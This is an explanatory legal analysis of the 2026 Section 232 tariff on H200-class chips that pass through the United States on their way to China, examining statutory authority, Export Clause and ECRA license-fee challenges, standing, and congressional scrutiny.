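Trump signed the proclamation imposing the tariff, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), on 14 January 2026. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports if the commerce secretary investigates and finds that they threaten national security. The secretary, Howard Lutnick, had sent Trump that finding on 22 December, two weeks after Trump announced the 25 percent. Lutnick found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs and depends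 on foreign suppliers for the rest.

The tariff covers very few products. A chip must fall into one of two bands defined by processing performance and memory bandwidth. On the government's performance measure, one band runs from 14,000 to 17,500 and the other from 20,800 to 21,100. The White House gave the H200 and MI325X as examples of covered chips. The H20 is too weak for either band, so the tariff did not replace the 15 percent on Nvidia's sales of that chip.

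Even for these chips, most American buyers pay no tariff. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and it lets Lutnick add other exemptions. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States".

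The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its half of the arrangement the next day. It had previously reviewed applications to sell H200s to China with a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) changed this to case-by-case review, but only for chips that leave from the United States. An application to ship the same chips straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. An independent, US-headquartered laboratory must also test the chips in the United States before export to confirm their specifications.

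H200 chips for a Chinese customer travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays a tariff of 25 percent of their value. After the laboratory tests them, they leave for China under an export license. Customs can usually refund the duty on goods that an importer later exports (known as drawback), but the proclamation rules that out for these chips.

Some of the rule's other conditions are export controls in the sense Harrell had in mind, because they limit how much a company can sell and to whom. For example, a company may ship to China at most half as many H200s as it ships to customers in the United States, and its Chinese customers must have procedures to keep unauthorized users off the chips. The rule does not mention the 25 percent.

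BIS lets the laboratory test a sample from each batch, so the test alone does not seem to require bringing every chip to America. BIS may want to keep the batch together until the laboratory has finished. But according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, it is "widely accepted" that the purpose of the American review is to let the government collect its 25 percent.

### Whether Section 232 allows it

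The proclamation addresses much of what Nvidia's general counsel had complained about. There is now a published regulation, and Trump can point to Section 232, a statute in which Congress gave presidents some power to tax imports. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Section 232 allows the president to charge fees on imports. In its February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs, the Court contrasted the emergency law with Section 232, which does authorize duties.

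The Congressional Research Service (CRS) considers it debatable whether Section 232 authorizes this tariff. The law allows the president to "adjust the imports" of a product that threatens national security, and Lutnick found that the country relies too heavily on foreign chips. A chip tested in America on its way to China does not add to that reliance. Together, the tariff and the BIS rule increase imports, because they bring in chips that would otherwise have gone directly to China. CRS suggests that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law allows imposing tariffs to adjust imports.

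It also presents the opposing argument that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by having chips for China made in the United States, so the tariff might encourage domestic manufacturing. The tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use. Dong dismisses that possibility too quickly when she writes that the proclamation exempts all chips for American data centers. The proclamation's annex counts a facility as a data center only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. An established company that put H200s in a smaller facility might owe the 25 percent tariff, unless it qualified for another exemption.

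That gives government lawyers an example of a domestic buyer who pays the tariff, although it does little to explain why the tariff should also apply to chips that are only passing through the country. The lawyers could also ask for the deference that courts have traditionally given presidents on tariffs. The Congressional Research Service warns that they may get less after *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

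### An import duty on exports

The government collects the charge when the chips enter the country, so it is formally an import duty and not the export tax that the Export Clause forbids. It also doesn't apply exclusively to exports or to all of them, since a few domestic buyers might pay it and a company that made H200s in America and sold them to China would not.

In substance, though, the charge looks very much like an export tax. The importer of an H200 owes nothing if the chip is going to a large AI data center in Texas, but owes a quarter of its value if the identical chip is going to a customer in China. The Supreme Court has allowed general taxes that reach exporters, but not taxes on goods "because of their intended exportation", which seems a fair description of the charge on the chip bound for China.

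Harrell made his case before this tariff existed, but his point that the 15 percent did nothing for security applies here too.

Dong compares the tariff with the tax on marine insurance that the Supreme Court struck down in 1915. The Court reasoned that insuring a voyage was an integral part of exporting, so a tax on the insurance was a tax on the export itself. Bringing an H200 into the United States is now a step in exporting it to China. If anything, Dong's case is stronger than the insurance case, because an exporter could ship goods without insurance but is unlikely to get a license without bringing the chips to the United States first.

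The detour gave the administration a statute to rely on, but it also weakened the Taiwan defense, the claim that the chips were never American exports. That was the best constitutional argument for the August deal. Dong herself writes that the Export Clause argument is stronger for the H200 because those chips will leave for China from the United States. The BIS rule makes it awkward for the government to argue otherwise, because it describes these shipments as exports from the United States and treats exports from abroad differently.

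It could still argue about timing. In the Court's baseball case, the goods entered the course of exportation when the seller delivered them to the export carrier, and an importer owes this tariff before that happens. But the Congressional Research Service suggests that if companies import the chips only to export them, a court might treat the chips as already in the course of exportation when they arrive. That seems the more realistic view, but the older cases involved goods that started out in the United States, so a court would have to extend those cases.

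The user fee exception is of little help to the government. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the administration had claimed the exception. The proclamation also sets the charge as a percentage of the chips' value, which makes it harder to justify as a fee for testing or paperwork.

The tariff may not apply to every chip that goes to China. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* cites a trade deal with Taiwan that the Commerce Department announced the same week. Taiwanese companies that build chip plants in America can import 2.5 times their planned American capacity duty-free during construction. If TSMC, which makes the H200, could use that allowance for chips on their way to China, some of those chips would avoid the tariff.

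### Whether it is still a license fee

Challengers could also argue that the tariff violates ECRA's ban on license fees, whether the charge is an import duty or an export tax. The Congressional Research Service gives some support to Dong's view that the ban covers the tariff, because the words "in connection with" might cover a charge imposed under another statute. It also notes that the tariff and the licensing rule were issued at almost the same time and appear designed to carry out one arrangement. However, it found no court decision interpreting the ban and did not predict how a judge would rule.

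Statements by both Trump and Huang make it harder for the government to argue that the tariff had nothing to do with the licenses. Dong quotes Trump as saying that "we're allowing them to do it" but that the United States is getting 25 percent of the chips' dollar value. According to Cameron, Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that the arrangement was a licensing mechanism that let Nvidia ship chips to China in return for payment.

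It may be hard to get a court to hear the claim, because ECRA shields BIS from ordinary lawsuits over agency decisions. Dong relies on an exception that lets judges step in when an agency violates a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Two earlier lawsuits against BIS failed because the plaintiffs could not identify such a prohibition, but Dong thinks the fee ban qualifies.

The fee ban is certainly mandatory, but it is less clear that it covers a customs duty the president imposes under a different law. Dong's argument therefore works better against the August deal, where Trump asked for money in return for a license. The shield does not block constitutional claims, so a challenger could still bring the Export Clause argument even if a judge refused to consider the fee ban.

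### Who could sue

A federal court will hear a challenge only from someone with standing, which means the charge has harmed them and a ruling could remedy the harm. Harrell had expected any challenge to come from an exporter. An exporter that has paid the 25 percent tariff is the most natural plaintiff, because it has lost a specific amount and could ask for it back, as IBM and U.S. Shoe did.

But an exporter might not want to win a challenge, because the government could respond by denying the licenses, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Nvidia would then lose the three quarters of each H200's price that it keeps after the charge. Huang told lawmakers that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift", and put the market Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year. Cameron also reports Huang saying that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for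 25 percent on its more advanced Blackwell chips.

Dong thinks many others could sue. These include companies that the licenses harm regardless of who pays the charge. Huawei has to compete with Nvidia for Chinese customers. Cloud companies such as Amazon may rent less computing power to Chinese firms that can now buy their own chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic face Chinese rivals with better hardware. American customers may wait longer for chips or pay more for them. She also includes companies, such as Apple, that depend on TSMC's limited manufacturing capacity. She argues that a plaintiff need not be in Nvidia's line of business, because a federal appeals court let oil companies challenge a rule that helped biofuel producers.

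To connect these harms to the charge, Dong relies on Trump's statements that he would not have granted the licenses without the money. Showing that a ruling would help is difficult. If a judge struck down the tariff and left the BIS rule in place, Nvidia could keep selling H200s in China without owing the 25 percent, which would leave Huawei worse off. Huawei would benefit only if the government responded by withdrawing the licenses, and that possibility also gives Nvidia a reason not to sue. A plaintiff would have to persuade the court that withdrawal was likely, and the government could undermine the claim by promising to keep the licenses in force.

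American chip customers face another obstacle to suing. BIS requires an exporter to certify that its sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States, so a customer who sued would need evidence of a delay or a higher price despite that certification.

Other possible plaintiffs suffer from the charge itself and would gain if it disappeared. Chinese buyers may have to pay higher prices, but Dong thinks they are very unlikely to sue because they would rather pay extra and get the chips. She also suggests states that tax Nvidia's income. Most of them calculate the tax roughly as follows:

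State tax = state rate × company's net income × (sales in the state ÷ sales everywhere)

Suppose a state taxes corporate income at 8 percent and Nvidia makes a tenth of its sales there. If Nvidia paid $1 billion in tariffs and could not pass on the cost, its net income would fall by $1 billion and the state would lose $8 million. The Supreme Court has allowed states to sue over the loss of specific tax revenue, so this theory of standing is promising. But if a state won and the government then stopped Nvidia's sales to China, the state could also lose tax revenue on the profits from those sales.

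In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, arguing that ECRA prohibits the government from requiring payment for a license. According to the Congressional Research Service, they asked the court for access to company records, not for an order canceling the arrangement.

### Congress and the money

The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could settle the statutory questions by amending Section 232 or ECRA, although Congress cannot authorize a tax that the Export Clause forbids. It also described a House bill, H.R. 6875, that would generally prohibit licenses to export certain chips to China and other countries unless Congress approved each license by joint resolution. By restricting the sales, the bill would also limit the government's opportunity to charge for them.

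By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms, according to files from the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Cameron describes. Not every approved chip has necessarily been sold, so this figure doesn't show how much the government has collected. If all of them were sold, the 25 percent tariff could bring in about $1.45 billion for every $10,000 of a chip's declared value.

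On 12 November Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two committees that handle taxes and tariffs, opened an investigation. They were responding to press reports that a Chinese intelligence asset had been close to Huang, and that Trump had allowed the H200 sales after learning of it. In a letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they described the route from Taiwan through American customs to China and said it "appears to be an unconstitutional export tax system". They told Lutnick to preserve his department's records on the tariff, the licenses and its dealings with Nvidia.

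Their request covers the report that Lutnick "allegedly transmitted" to Trump on 22 December 2025. Section 232 requires the government to publish such a report but sets no deadline. The report did not appear to be public in March, when the Congressional Research Service wrote its analysis. It could show whether officials had a security reason to tax chips on their way to China. Wyden will soon be better placed to press for it. He signed another letter, which the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published on 2 December, as the committee's incoming chair.

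Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave his account of the tariff's origin on television after Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified that day. He said that Teter had objected to the payment on the H20 and that Trump then "designed a way to get around the Constitution" (Palmer, 2026, *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*). The testimony that Gooding quotes supports his claim about Teter's objection but does not explain why the administration chose a tariff. Meeks's explanation fits the order of events, and the proclamation did supply the regulation that Nvidia had found missing, but his explanation is still one opponent's inference about the president's motive.

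The administration has defended the sales more clearly than the tariff. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave a reason to grant the licenses in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, arguing that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In his proclamation, Trump defended the tariff as a way to encourage domestic manufacturing and reduce reliance on imported chips, but he did not explain how taxing chips that are about to leave the country would do much to achieve either goal.

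Lutnick may have to give a fuller explanation. Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports that he will face senators' questions about the sales, and EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia's China-Related Chip Risks* (2026) puts his sworn testimony on 17 December.
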